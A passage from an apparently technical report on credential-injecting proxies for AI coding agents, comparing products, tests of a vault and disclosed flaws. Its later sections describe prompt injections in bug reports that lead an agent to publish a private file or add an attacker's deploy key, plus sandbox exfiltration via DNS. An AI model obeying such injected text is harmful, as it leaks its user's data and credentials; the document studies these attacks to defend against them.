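A proxy that added a GitHub token to every request would let anyone who could connect to it use that token. Many proxies therefore require a credential of their own. fnox creates a random password for each session, which stops other users of a shared machine from using the developer's credentials through the proxy. Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy* serves many agents at once, and each agent sends a short-lived identity token with every request. The proxy rejects requests without a valid token and adds only the secrets that the agent has permission to use.

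The agent can read this session token, and if a command prints all the environment variables, the token goes into the transcript as part of the proxy's address. But GitHub would not accept the token, and a thief would need a network route to the proxy to use it there. fnox accepts connections only from the same machine, and Infisical tells customers to keep the proxy on a private network that only the agents' machines can reach.

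sproxy, a small open-source proxy, uses one string as both placeholder and session token. Each variable holds a random handle that differs from session to session and stops working when the session ends. In Infisical's newer product, the operator can set a session to last 30 minutes, eight hours, seven days or forever. According to Infisical, revoking a session takes effect on running agents within 60 seconds by default. Choosing "forever" recreates a long-lived bearer token, though one that is useful only at the proxy.

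A session token does not limit which requests the agent can make. In ZenML's demonstration, any request to the permitted host receives the real header, whatever its method or path. The tutorial recommends adding rules for method and path in a real system.

Session tokens also complicate checkpoints. A sandbox restored from last week's snapshot has last week's token, which the proxy no longer accepts, so the operator has to give the restored programs a new one. A fixed placeholder avoids this. It can also prevent programs that read a key only at startup from sending the old key after the owner has replaced it. E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* explains that E2B stores only a reference to the secret in the sandbox's network settings, and that its proxy looks up the current value for each request. A program restored from an old snapshot should therefore authenticate with the new key.

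### How four products match requests

Docker Sandboxes runs agents in small virtual machines on the user's computer, with a proxy outside them. Deno, which makes a system for running JavaScript programs, runs sandboxes in its cloud. Infisical recommends running its proxy on a separate machine. The table compares these three with fnox.

| System | Where the real secret is | What the agent sees | What a request must match | Where the secret can go | Hosts without a rule |
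|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | The keychain of the user's computer | `proxy-managed`, or a random placeholder | Domain; for custom secrets, header too | Headers | Blocked unless the user's policy allows them |
| Deno Sandbox | Deno's cloud service | A long placeholder | Host | Requests to approved hosts | Allowed by default |
| Infisical Agent Proxy | Infisical's secrets store and the proxy's memory | Nothing, or a placeholder | The agent's identity; host, and optionally port and path | Header, URL or body, as configured | Allowed by default |
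| fnox | A store the user chooses, and fnox's memory | A placeholder | Domain and position in the request; optionally method and path | One header or one query parameter | Refused by default |

Docker's *Manage credentials* lists six domains for its built-in GitHub service. A request to any of them can carry the token, whether it reads a file or deletes a repository. fnox's sample rule blocks DELETE requests even if the token permits deletion. This limits what an agent can do with a token it can use but never holds, although POST and PATCH requests can also do a lot of damage.

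The last column concerns data more than credentials. Deno's *Security* says that its sandboxes can reach any host unless the developer lists the permitted ones. Without such a list, code in the sandbox could send the project's source code to an attacker's server, although a placeholder sent there would be worthless. Infisical allows unmatched hosts because agents need to read documentation and install packages. Varlock, which makes a similar proxy, says in *Docker Sandboxes* that Docker's policy blocks every domain the user has not allowed.

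A proxy can insert the secret by writing the header itself, ignoring whatever the agent sent, or by finding a placeholder in the request and replacing it. Infisical recommends writing the header for most services. It recommends a placeholder when the service expects its key somewhere other than a header, or when the agent won't attempt the request without a real-looking key, which Infisical says happens often.

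A proxy that replaces placeholders with real credentials needs to limit where in a request it does so. Otherwise, an agent could post a GitHub comment containing a placeholder, and the proxy would publish the real token in it. In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* still described replacing placeholders for custom secrets anywhere in a request. By early December, Docker had restricted replacement to chosen headers. Infisical makes customers list the parts of a request that the proxy may search and calls this list the security boundary.

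These products are changing quickly. In July 2026, Infisical announced Agent Proxy as the commercial successor to its open-source program Agent Vault, and said that companies including Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare had described similar designs. By December, Infisical had deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of a new product, also called Agent Vault, which can also restrict a service to certain methods and paths. Existing Agent Proxy set-ups still work, but customers have to rebuild them before Infisical removes Agent Proxy.

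### Credentials that are hard to inject

Injection is easiest when a service expects a fixed key in a fixed header. Telegram, a messaging service, instead expects a bot's key in the URL path. Infisical can replace a placeholder in the path with the real key. nono, another proxy, can do the same, and its source code on Docs.rs includes a setting for such URLs. fnox never rewrites paths or request bodies, so it cannot inject Telegram keys.

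fnox does support services that take a key as a query parameter, the part of an address after the question mark. It requires the placeholder to appear exactly once, in the parameter that the rule names, and refuses the request otherwise. fnox recommends a header wherever the service accepts one, because web servers often record query strings in their logs. No proxy can prevent that copy, since the receiving server needs the real key.

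Encoding causes a smaller problem. If a program encodes a placeholder password in a Base64 login header, like the `deploy:bluebird7` one, a proxy that searches the header for the placeholder will not find it. Infisical avoids the search by building the whole header from the stored username and password.

#### Secrets that never cross the network

Some protocols never send the secret at all. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, has a login method called SCRAM. The client and the server each contribute a fresh random value, $r_c$ and $r_s$, and the server also sends a salt, a random value that it keeps for that account. The client then returns a proof that it computes from all of these and the password:

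$$\text{proof} = f(\text{password},\ \text{salt},\ r_c,\ r_s)$$

If the client starts with a placeholder instead of the password, it computes the wrong proof, and the proxy cannot fix this by replacing text because the placeholder does not appear in the proof. sproxy therefore acts as a database server towards the agent. The agent's client connects to a local port and logs in with a session token, while sproxy opens a separate connection to the real database and logs in with the password. Infisical offers a similar local port, but the agent does not log in, and access ends after an hour by default. Both designs must handle PostgreSQL's own protocol, so support for one database does not carry over to another.

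This would have helped the users whose database passwords Claude Code saved in permission rules. With sproxy, an approved `psql` command could contain at most a session token, which would stop working when the session ended, even if someone committed the settings file to a public repository.

Amazon's cloud poses a similar difficulty for every request. The client uses its secret key $k$ to sign the text of the request $r$, which covers the method, the address and a fingerprint of the body. In simplified form, the signature is

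$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, r)$$

where HMAC is a standard function for combining a key with a message. (Amazon first derives a temporary signing key from $k$, which does not change the argument.) The client sends $r$ and $s$ but never $k$. A signature made with a placeholder is useless, and there is nothing in it to replace. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*, which describes the proxy in the Hermes agent, classes such services as uncovered, and Hermes warns users who have credentials for them.

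A proxy could handle requests to Amazon by holding $k$ and signing each request after the agent has finished it. It would have to implement Amazon's signing rules exactly, and it could not change any signed part afterwards. Some developers may prefer to give the agent a short-lived Amazon credential instead.

SSH also relies on signatures. A program called an SSH agent, which long predates AI agents and is unrelated to them, holds the private key and signs login challenges for other programs. Docker forwards the user's SSH agent into its sandboxes by default, so code inside can request signatures but cannot copy the key. Infisical's proxy does not handle SSH, and the company advises customers to use HTTPS with an injected token instead.

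#### Secrets that arrive in responses

The OAuth standard lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. After the user signs in, the service returns an access token and usually a refresh token in the body of a response. A proxy that edits only requests would therefore pass these secrets to the agent.

For agents that support it, Docker runs the sign-in on the user's computer, and the proxy manages later refreshes. The sandbox receives stand-ins for the tokens, so a skill like google-workspace, which printed both of its tokens, would print only stand-ins. The proxy must recognise the tokens for this to work, and Docker does not support services that return the refresh token under a non-standard name. A developer can also turn on a passthrough option, which sends the real tokens into the sandbox. In August 2026, Docker warned that its managed sign-in did not work for third-party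 agents, and that logging in inside such an agent's sandbox stored the real token there.

Services may also send back a key that the agent did not request, for example in an error message that lists the request's headers. The proxy can remove the key because it knows the exact value. For custom secrets, Docker masks the value in plain text, Base64 and two other encodings. It cannot detect a value that the service has split across fields, and it does not inspect WebSocket messages, which many services use for live updates.

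#### Programs that reject the proxy or the placeholder

Interception works only if programs accept the proxy's certificate. Some programs use certificate pinning, accepting only a particular certificate for their service even if a trusted authority has signed another, so they refuse to connect through the proxy. The user can exempt the service from interception, as in sproxy, but then the proxy cannot insert anything, and the program needs the real secret or has to do without it.

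Other programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities or ignore the variable that contains the proxy's address. fnox worked with curl, wget and programs written in Python, Node and Go on Linux, but its developers had not tested Java, .NET or some kinds of Rust program. A program that ignores the proxy's address connects directly and sends the service the placeholder, so the call fails but the secret stays safe.

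If E2B's proxy cannot find a secret, perhaps because someone misspelled its name, it forwards the request without the header. The service then returns an ordinary authentication error, which looks to the agent like an expired key. If the agent asks the user for a working key, the user may paste one into the chat, which puts the key in the agent's context.

Some programs also check a key's format before they send anything. A program that expects a GitHub token may reject `proxy-managed` because it does not begin with `ghp_`. fnox, Infisical and Docker's custom secrets let the developer choose a placeholder in the right format, but such a placeholder also matches the rules of secret scanners. A scanner that checks keys with the issuing service can dismiss it, but one that only compares formats will report a false leak.

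### The costs of a proxy

The proxy has to decrypt a request to insert a key, so it can also read everything else in the request. This includes the conversation if the proxy also supplies the key for the model provider, as Docker's does for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. This adds little risk on a developer's own computer, where the transcript is stored anyway. With a shared or hosted proxy, another machine, and perhaps another company, can read or record prompts, much like the routers and resellers in the Dragos study. fnox limits this by decrypting only traffic to hosts that have a rule. It logs each decrypted request's method, domain, path and secret name, but not its headers or body.

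A proxy also collects secrets in one place. Infisical's shared proxy needs permission to read every secret that any of its agents might use. It keeps each agent's secrets in memory until the agent has made no requests for about ten minutes. A flaw like the one that exposed Ollama's memory would be more serious in a shared proxy, since it could reveal the credentials of many agents at once. Docker uses the operating system's keychain where it can, but on Linux machines without one it stores secrets in a file protected only by file permissions.

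The certificate authority's private key needs protection too. Anyone who obtained it and could intercept the traffic could impersonate websites to the programs that trust the authority. fnox never writes this key to disk and discards it at the end of the session. Infisical's main key stays on the company's server, and each proxy has an intermediate certificate that lasts seven days.

When a key leaks, the owner of a central store can replace it without touching the agents. Infisical's proxy picks up the replacement within a minute by default. Docker's proxy can take longer, because it keeps a service key fetched from an outside password manager for 55 minutes by default. If the owner revokes the old key immediately, requests may fail for up to that long.

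None of this protects a secret that the agent can fetch itself. Without a sandbox, an agent that runs under the developer's account can ignore the proxy and get the token from fnox with a single command. fnox has an optional sandbox for Linux and macOS that blocks every network route except the proxy and hides fnox's files and common credential folders. The rest of the home folder remains readable, so a key stored somewhere unusual is still exposed unless the user adds its location to the list of hidden locations.

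Finally, someone has to configure the proxy for every service, because services differ in where they require the key. Anthropic requires it in the `x-api-key` header, Microsoft's Azure in `api-key`, and many others in `Authorization`. Infisical supplied ready-made settings for more than 30 services, and Docker has 11 built in, but these have gaps. For example, Docker's GitHub service does not cover GitHub's registry for npm packages. To install a private package, a developer has to register a second secret for the registry's domain, put the placeholder in an environment variable inside the sandbox, and edit the project's npm settings to use it. Pasting the real token into the npm settings would take a few seconds, which may be why so many tokens end up in such files.

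## Tests of credential injection and the risks that remain

A proxy is worth setting up only if the agent can't get at the key. On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested this on Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product. They ran their tests as ordinary code inside the sandbox, so they could see only what an agent's code would see, and not the vault's internals.

The vault keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service. The record contains the service's address, its key and the header that carries the key. The agent's code receives only the connector's name, and the vault adds the key to requests to that address. The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub.

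### Sixteen probes of Corvic's vault

The researchers ran 16 probes in seven groups, including environment variables, files and requests to unrelated services. They decided beforehand what would count as a pass for each probe, and all 16 passed.

In the GitHub experiment, code that contained no credential sent GitHub a request for the logged-in user, and GitHub returned an account. The request had no `Authorization` header when the code prepared it, so the vault must have added one afterwards.

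Across the two experiments, the researchers also looked for keys that an agent might find in 20 environment variables, the process's `environ` file, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and the usual folders for mounted secrets. They found none. They also tried two addresses where programs on a cloud machine can often get a login for the machine itself, but both attempts timed out after six seconds.

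A vault that attached the GitHub key to every request would have passed all of these probes. The researchers therefore added negative controls, requests that should not carry the key. They sent these to two unrelated APIs and to three echo services, which return whatever request they receive. The echoed requests contained no key, and OpenAI's API replied that authentication was missing.

The successful GitHub call was the positive control. Without it, the clean echoes would have been weak evidence, because a vault that never added a key would have produced them too.

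The FRED experiment had no working positive control. FRED takes its key as a query parameter, but the connector was set to send it in an `Authorization` header, and FRED's response reported a missing key. Kenney and colleagues describe this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since no key went to the wrong place, and they did not count it as a security pass or failure. This was the only call in the experiment that could have shown the vault adding a key. The evidence that the vault sends keys only to the right host therefore comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which used two echo services and one unrelated API.

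The search for keys could also have missed a FRED key. It looked for the opening characters of common key formats and for variable names that suggest a secret. FRED's keys are 32 lower-case letters and digits with no fixed opening, so the search could only have found one by its variable name. Searching for the exact value would have been more reliable, but the test code would then have needed the key, or at least a hash of it.

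Because the researchers chose the probes themselves, 16 passes out of 16 do not give a failure rate. They also list what they did not test:

- redirects, in which a service sends the program on to another address;
- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine behind a host name after a check has approved the name;
- the refreshing of OAuth tokens;
- an attacker's takeover of a service that is supposed to receive the key.

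They did not verify how the vault encrypts its keys, how it separates one customer from another or whether its logs are complete.

Tests should cover redirects, because other agent software has leaked credentials through them. GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. When a website redirected a request to another site, OpenClaw removed the `Authorization` header but forwarded keys in other headers, such as `X-Api-Key`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49949* (2026), CodexBar also leaked keys and browser cookies through redirects. Neither program is a credential proxy. If the agent's program follows the redirect, a proxy can check the second request against its rules and refuse to add the key. A proxy that follows redirects on the agent's behalf has to repeat the check itself.

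### Scores that are not measurements

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
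| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they use them only to set priorities. A fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the risk has halved, because a likelihood rated 4 isn't necessarily twice one rated 2. The change from 20 to 15 could come from lowering a single rating by one step. The largest fall is also open to question, because a vault gives users less reason to paste a key into the chat but can't stop them from doing so.

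The order of the scores is more informative. The two highest scores with the vault are for connectors with too many permissions and for prompt injection, and both attacks can work even if the agent doesn't have the key. The researchers suggest replacing the injection score with a measurement from an established benchmark, such as AgentDojo or InjecAgent, run on agents that use a vault.

### Misusing a key without seeing it

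An agent that has never held a token can't print it, but can still make harmful requests with it. Suppose a developer's agent works through fnox with the sample rule described earlier, which allows GET, POST and PATCH requests for repositories under one account. The developer asks the agent to sort new bug reports on a public project. One report, from a stranger, contains instructions to copy a file from a private repository in the same account into a reply. If the model follows them, the agent reads the file with a GET request and publishes it with a POST request. Both requests match the rule, so the proxy adds the token to both.

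This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a folder where its owner also kept billing records. A user named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

*Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the language-model case from the traditional problem, in which it is unclear whose authority the program is acting on. A language model may have only one user, but it can't reliably distinguish that user's request to fetch a page from instructions written in the page.

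In another version, the user is the one who lacks permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it using a set $R$ of permitted pairs, each consisting of a person or program and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent can open the database because it also does administrative work. A shared proxy makes this more likely if it uses one powerful key for many people's requests. The remedy is to check the user's own permissions, or to give each user a separate OAuth token, as Kenney and colleagues recommend.

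In the bug report case, GitHub would have refused the agent's request for the private file if the token had only allowed it to read and answer bug reports on the public project. GitHub enforces a token's scope itself, so this protection works even if the proxy makes a mistake. Checking the user's permissions would not have helped, because the developer is allowed to read the private file and reply to the stranger.

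A fixed program outside the model can also check each action. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking a request's host, method, path and format, how much data it covers and whether the user is entitled to make it. In the example, a rule that allowed only the public project's repository would have blocked the GET request. But if the agent already had the private file on disk, the program would have had only an ordinary reply to a bug report to check, and it couldn't easily have detected whether the text was confidential.

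The researchers recommend asking a person before the agent takes actions with serious consequences, such as deletion, publication, bulk export, money transfers and permission changes. Approvals work best when they are rare, since people who see requests all day may stop reading them, like the security developer who approved commands after half a second. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a more formal arrangement in which a person signs a limited mandate for the agent and approves certain actions individually, if necessary from another device. The agent's keys stay in hardware, and a record links each action to the person who authorised it.

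An attacker may not need a credential to steal a file. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes did not apply its list of permitted hosts to DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses. Code in a sandbox could put pieces of a file into made-up host names under an attacker's domain and look those names up. The lookups would carry the file to the attacker, even though the sandbox could not connect to the attacker's server.

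### Stolen session tokens

With many proxies, the agent still holds one working secret, its session token. Anyone who steals this token and can reach the proxy can make any request the agent could, although the proxy still applies its rules to those requests and logs them.

Two flaws published in July 2026 exposed local credentials of this kind. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw, which would send the credentials for its local Gateway service to a model-chosen address on the same machine. An attacker would have needed influence over the model and a program listening at that address. The other was in the command-line tool of Coder, a company that makes remote workspaces for developers. According to an entry republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links to outside apps could contain a placeholder for the user's session token, which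 the tool replaced with the real token without checking where the link led.

One answer is to bind each session to the program or machine that started it, so that a copied token fails elsewhere. Jin and colleagues include this kind of protection in CapSeal and plan to evaluate the prototype against prompt injection, tool misuse and SSH abuse. Binding can't stop malicious code already running inside the agent's process, so sessions should still be short and their rules narrow.

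### Keys returned or created by a permitted service

A service can send a key back to the agent, so proxies also filter responses. An October 2026 entry on stack.watch, a site that tracks software flaws, describes a bug that defeated this filter in Docker Sandboxes. Host names are not case-sensitive, but Docker's proxy treated them as if they were when it decided whether to hide the tokens in a sign-in response. Code in the sandbox could reach the genuine service under a name such as `API.example.com` and, if the user completed the sign-in, receive the real access and refresh tokens.

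An attacker could also use a prompt injection to make an agent register the attacker's own key with GitHub. A token with administrator rights over a repository can add a deploy key, which opens that repository to whoever holds the matching private key. The request to add the key is a POST to a repository under the permitted account, so it matches fnox's sample rule. A response filter would find nothing to remove, because the private key never left the attacker's computer. The attacker could then use the repository without the agent or the proxy, and the new key might keep working after the developer revoked the original token.

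The intruder in the Dragos experiment tried something similar, using stolen AWS keys to add user accounts. The best protection is a token that lacks permission to create keys or accounts. If the agent needs that permission, the proxy can hold each creation request until a person approves it.

### Rules that send a key to the wrong place

On 30 November 2026, the security company Endor Labs disclosed a flaw that let attackers obtain real keys from Docker's proxy. Peyton Kennedy, who found it, describes it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that anyone can publish. A kit specifies the services its agent needs and the domains that should receive each key.

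When a developer first runs another company's kit, Docker asks for approval and records the approved domains. According to Docker's documentation, it would ask again if the kit later requested other domains. But Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reports that the affected versions recorded the approved domains without enforcing them. An attacker could publish a harmless kit, wait for developers to approve it, and then release an update that named the attacker's server as the destination. The next time a developer launched the kit, the proxy would send the real key to that server without asking for approval.

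凤凰网's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) reports that the flaw affected 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Developers could not use Docker's policy log to check whether a key had leaked, because it recorded an ordinary permitted connection and not the proxy's addition of a key. Docker rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10, partly because an attack depended on an earlier approval and a later launch. The flaw was introduced in version 0.43.0 and fixed in version 0.55.0. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to update, review their approvals, and replace their keys if they notice anything suspicious.

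Probes like those of Kenney and colleagues would probably have missed this flaw, because with an honest kit the key would have reached the right service and the echo services would have received nothing. To catch the flaw, a test would have had to change the destination after the approval and then check whether the proxy refused to send the key.

Rules can also be too broad even when the software works correctly. Docker lets a custom secret apply to every subdomain of a domain, which is dangerous if strangers can register subdomains there. Secrets are also available to all sandboxes by default, although a user can limit one to a single sandbox. According to Docker's release notes, version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, stopped the proxy from filling in custom secrets that had no destination hosts.

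Some exceptions are deliberate. According to Docker's documentation, kits in an older format receive the credentials they declare without this approval step. Anyone who turns on the OAuth passthrough option should treat the tokens as if there were no proxy, by redacting them from records and keeping their lifetimes short.

microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* describes stricter defaults. This sandbox software requires a list of allowed hosts for each secret, verifies the host's identity, and fills in secrets only in headers unless the developer permits other positions. It also handles placeholders that turn up elsewhere in one of three ways:

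- It can let a placeholder through unchanged, for example in a trace on its way to a monitoring service.
- It can block the request, for example when a prompt injection has told the agent to send its key to an unknown domain.
- It can shut down the sandbox, for example when an installation script tries to send out a publishing key during a build, because the developer can no longer trust what the build produces.

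Blocking or shutting down also makes a placeholder useful as an alarm, rather like a canary credential.

### Attacks on the proxy and its host

All these defences depend on the proxy and the machine that runs it. stack.watch lists 12 flaws in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, and several allowed code to reach outside the sandbox. The most serious, rated 9.4, was in file sharing on macOS and let malicious code in a sandbox read and change files on the user's computer, and possibly run programs there. An attacker who can run programs on the proxy's computer may be able to obtain the secrets from their source.

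A flaw in a proxy can also expose data without exposing any secret. Docker's proxy removed other credentials from a request only if it recognised them as its own placeholders. Malicious code in the sandbox could therefore add the attacker's own key in a second header, and the proxy would forward both that key and the real one. Some services would then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, where the attacker might be able to read the request's contents. If the service was a model provider, those contents could be the agent's whole conversation.

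Nvidia has had such problems too, in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-65085 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in the proxy through which OpenShell sends requests to models, which Nvidia warned might disclose information or allow tampering. OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026) describes another flaw, rated 8.8 for severity, through which a malicious gateway could run commands, but neither notice mentions stolen keys.

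Separating the proxy from the agent's machine limits what an attacker gains by escaping from the sandbox. Giving each proxy only a few narrowly scoped secrets limits what an attacker gains by taking over the proxy itself. Kenney and colleagues also recommend rehearsing how to revoke and replace keys before an incident.

No independent group appears to have published a test of several credential proxies under the same conditions. Counts of disclosed flaws are a poor substitute because they depend on how many people have looked and on whether the maker publishes what they find. Outside researchers may never have examined a small proxy with no flaws on record, so it is not necessarily safer than Docker's product, which has 12.

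## Short-lived credentials and the length of exposure

If a key is short-lived, a thief who steals it through a flaw like the one in Docker's proxy can use it only until it expires, even if nobody notices the theft. But programs then need a way to get new credentials, and if they use a permanent key for this, a thief can steal that key instead.

### Getting a token without a stored key

Workload identity removes the permanent key by relying on the platform that runs the program. The platform started the program, so it can sign a statement identifying the program. OpenID Connect, better known for letting people sign in to one website with an account from another, provides a standard format for these statements.

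Suppose a coding agent runs in a GitHub workflow and has to upload a file to Amazon's cloud:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs one that names the repository, the branch and the intended recipient, and that expires within minutes.
2. The job sends the identity token to Amazon's token service.
3. Amazon checks the signature with GitHub's public key and compares the token's contents with a rule that the owner of the Amazon account wrote earlier.
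4. If they match, Amazon returns a temporary credential. By default it lasts an hour, and it permits only the actions that the owner has chosen.

The owner never stores an Amazon key in GitHub, so nobody can steal one from there. However, a rule that requires only GitHub's signature would accept workflows from any GitHub repository. Other code in the same job can request an identity token, so a malicious step like the tj-actions one could still obtain a temporary credential.

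Companies can do something similar on their own servers with SPIFFE, an open standard for naming and identifying programs. In SPIRE, the best-known implementation, a local service first proves which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a program connects, the local service gets details about it from the operating system, such as its user account and container. If these details match a registered rule, the program receives a certificate, which lasts an hour by default. If the rule checks only the user account, any command an agent runs under that account can get the same certificate.

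### Passwords created for one task

Many databases accept only a username and password. HashiCorp's Vault can create these on demand. It logs in to the database as an administrator, creates a user with a random password and limited permissions, and gives the program the login with a lease of, say, one hour. The program can renew the lease up to a maximum. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the user.

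If each agent session has its own database user, the owner can cancel one session's access without affecting the others, and the database's records show which session did what. A password that Claude Code saved in a permission rule would also soon stop working.

But Vault can delete the user only if it is running and can reach the database, so a login can outlast its lease. PostgreSQL can also store an expiry date for a password, but it checks the date only at login, so a thief who is already connected can stay connected.

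The program also needs a login for Vault itself, and malware looks for such logins. VentureBeat describes a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations, that collected Vault, GitHub and AWS tokens and searched Claude Code's settings file. The Nx team removed that version within 11 minutes. A thief with a Vault token can request new database logins for as long as the token works, however short each login's lease is.

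### Tokens bound to a key

Unlike a bearer token, a bound token works only together with a private key that the client keeps and never sends.

DPoP, an extension to the OAuth standard, does this with a signature on each request. The client creates a key pair and receives a token containing a fingerprint (a hash) of the client's public key. With every request, the client sends the token, the public key and a short signed proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the public key matches the fingerprint and that the signature is valid. If the diagnostic script in the GitHub example printed such a request, the transcript would contain the token and one proof, but not the private key needed to sign another.

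A thief who acts fast might still reuse that one proof. It is valid only briefly and for one method and address, but it does not cover the request's body, so the thief could send different contents to the same address. The service can prevent this by rejecting any proof whose unique number has already been used.

Mutual TLS binds a token to the client's certificate. When the connection is set up, the client proves that it holds the certificate's private key, and the service compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the token. If a proxy decrypts the traffic, this check fails unless the proxy holds the client's key, because the service is connected to the proxy instead of the client.

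Binding a token to a key held by the client protects against theft from logs and transcripts, but a snapshot of the client's memory may contain both the token and the key. Storing the key in a hardware chip keeps it out of the snapshot, though malicious code on the same machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip while it runs.

### One task with three lifetimes

Suppose the developer in the GitHub example gives the agent a new bearer credential at 9:00, and the script prints it immediately. The transcript stays on disk for months. The table shows how long the credential would still work for someone who steals the transcript.

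| Time of theft | 90-day key | One-hour token | Five-minute token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | Almost 90 days | 50 minutes | Expired |
| After a day | 89 days | Expired | Expired |
| After 30 days | 60 days | Expired | Expired |

The five-minute token defeats all three thefts, and the one-hour token defeats the later two. The 90-day key defeats none of them. More generally, a thief who takes the transcript $s$ minutes after the credential was issued, and needs another $u$ minutes to use it, succeeds only if

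$$s + u < L$$

where $L$ is the credential's lifetime in minutes. A thief who steals the one-hour token after ten minutes but waits until the afternoon to try it gets nothing.

The table applies only if the agent prints just its first credential. A 40-minute task needs at least eight five-minute tokens, and if the script prints each new one, a theft at 9:10 may include a token that still works. Expiry also does little against someone who copies requests as they arrive, as the attacker in the largest Dragos breach apparently did. For such an attacker, $s$ is close to zero, and every new request can contain a new token.

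Short lifetimes help most with archives, such as the traces stolen from Cursor. If agents print $r$ new credentials a day and each lasts $L$ days, then about $rL$ of the credentials in the archive work at any moment. At 100 new credentials a day, the archive would contain about 9,000 working 90-day keys or about four working one-hour tokens. With five-minute tokens, it would usually contain no working ones.

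### How quickly attackers use what they find

Attackers tried some of the planted Dragos keys within hours, and keys in public code attract attention even sooner. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security published canary AWS keys in one public repository on each of three code-hosting sites. The GitHub key was used 43 times in the first hour, the GitLab key twice, and the Bitbucket key not at all in 48 hours. Truffle Security attributes the difference to how easily programs can track new changes on each site. One key per site is a small sample. Researchers and security companies also test exposed keys, so the 43 uses were not necessarily attacks.

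The fastest reported theft involved AI agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a tool that also appeared in the Dragos study, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Programs use these secrets as passwords to sign in to a company's Microsoft services. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the sign-ins began on 28 October and all came from one network address, and that in one case the attackers took data from storage accounts and from Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets.

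*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article that McDaniel wrote for GitGuardian, describes an agent that was taking data from a key vault about five minutes after it began searching GitHub. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, but it corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

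The five minutes are measured from the start of the search, when the secret may already have been public for months. They therefore indicate $u$, the time an attacker needs, but not $s$, the credential's age when it is stolen. An agent this fast could use a one-hour token that it found ten minutes after issue. Even a five-minute token would be at risk if the agent found it immediately.

Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped in this case, because the attacker had the secret used to obtain them. Workload identity would have helped, because it leaves no application secret for a developer to publish. The secrets in the key vault are a further problem, because each has its own lifetime.

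The security company Tracebit ran ARTEX 59 times in AWS environments, and ARTEX touched a planted decoy every time, usually within five minutes (*ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*). Decoys can therefore warn an owner early, but a person or program still has to revoke the credentials. Truffle Security built an automatic workflow that revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after someone pushed it to a repository, faster than any scraper the researchers had observed. Such a workflow works only on secrets that its scanner recognises and that the issuer lets a program revoke.

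Attackers also have little reason to be selective. McDaniel estimates that running an attacking agent costs a few dollars, so even a key that looks unimportant can be worth trying.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

Most credentials leaked in public code stay valid far longer than attackers need. Three studies tested leaked credentials with the services that issued them, and each measured something different.

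| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Secrets from public GitHub code that worked in 2022 | Over 64% still worked in January 2026 |
| Truffle Security, GitLab and Bitbucket | More than 22,000 secrets that worked in autumn 2025 | 80.9% still worked six months later |
| Truffle Security, GitHub | Candidate credentials in 224 million public repositories | 543,699 worked in July 2026, with a median age of 784 days |

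GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring how long a leaked secret keeps working, because it tests the same group repeatedly. Nearly 70% of the secrets from 2022 still worked in January 2025, and less than a tenth of those stopped working over the following year. If that rate continued, half of the rest would still work nearly eight years later. Of the secrets found in 2025, 77% were still valid, which suggests that most owners who act do so in the first year.

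In the GitLab and Bitbucket study, the researchers had notified users and issuers, so a lack of notification can't explain the 80.9%. In 63.7% of cases, the developers did not try to fix the problem. Others removed the key from the current version of the file but did not revoke it.

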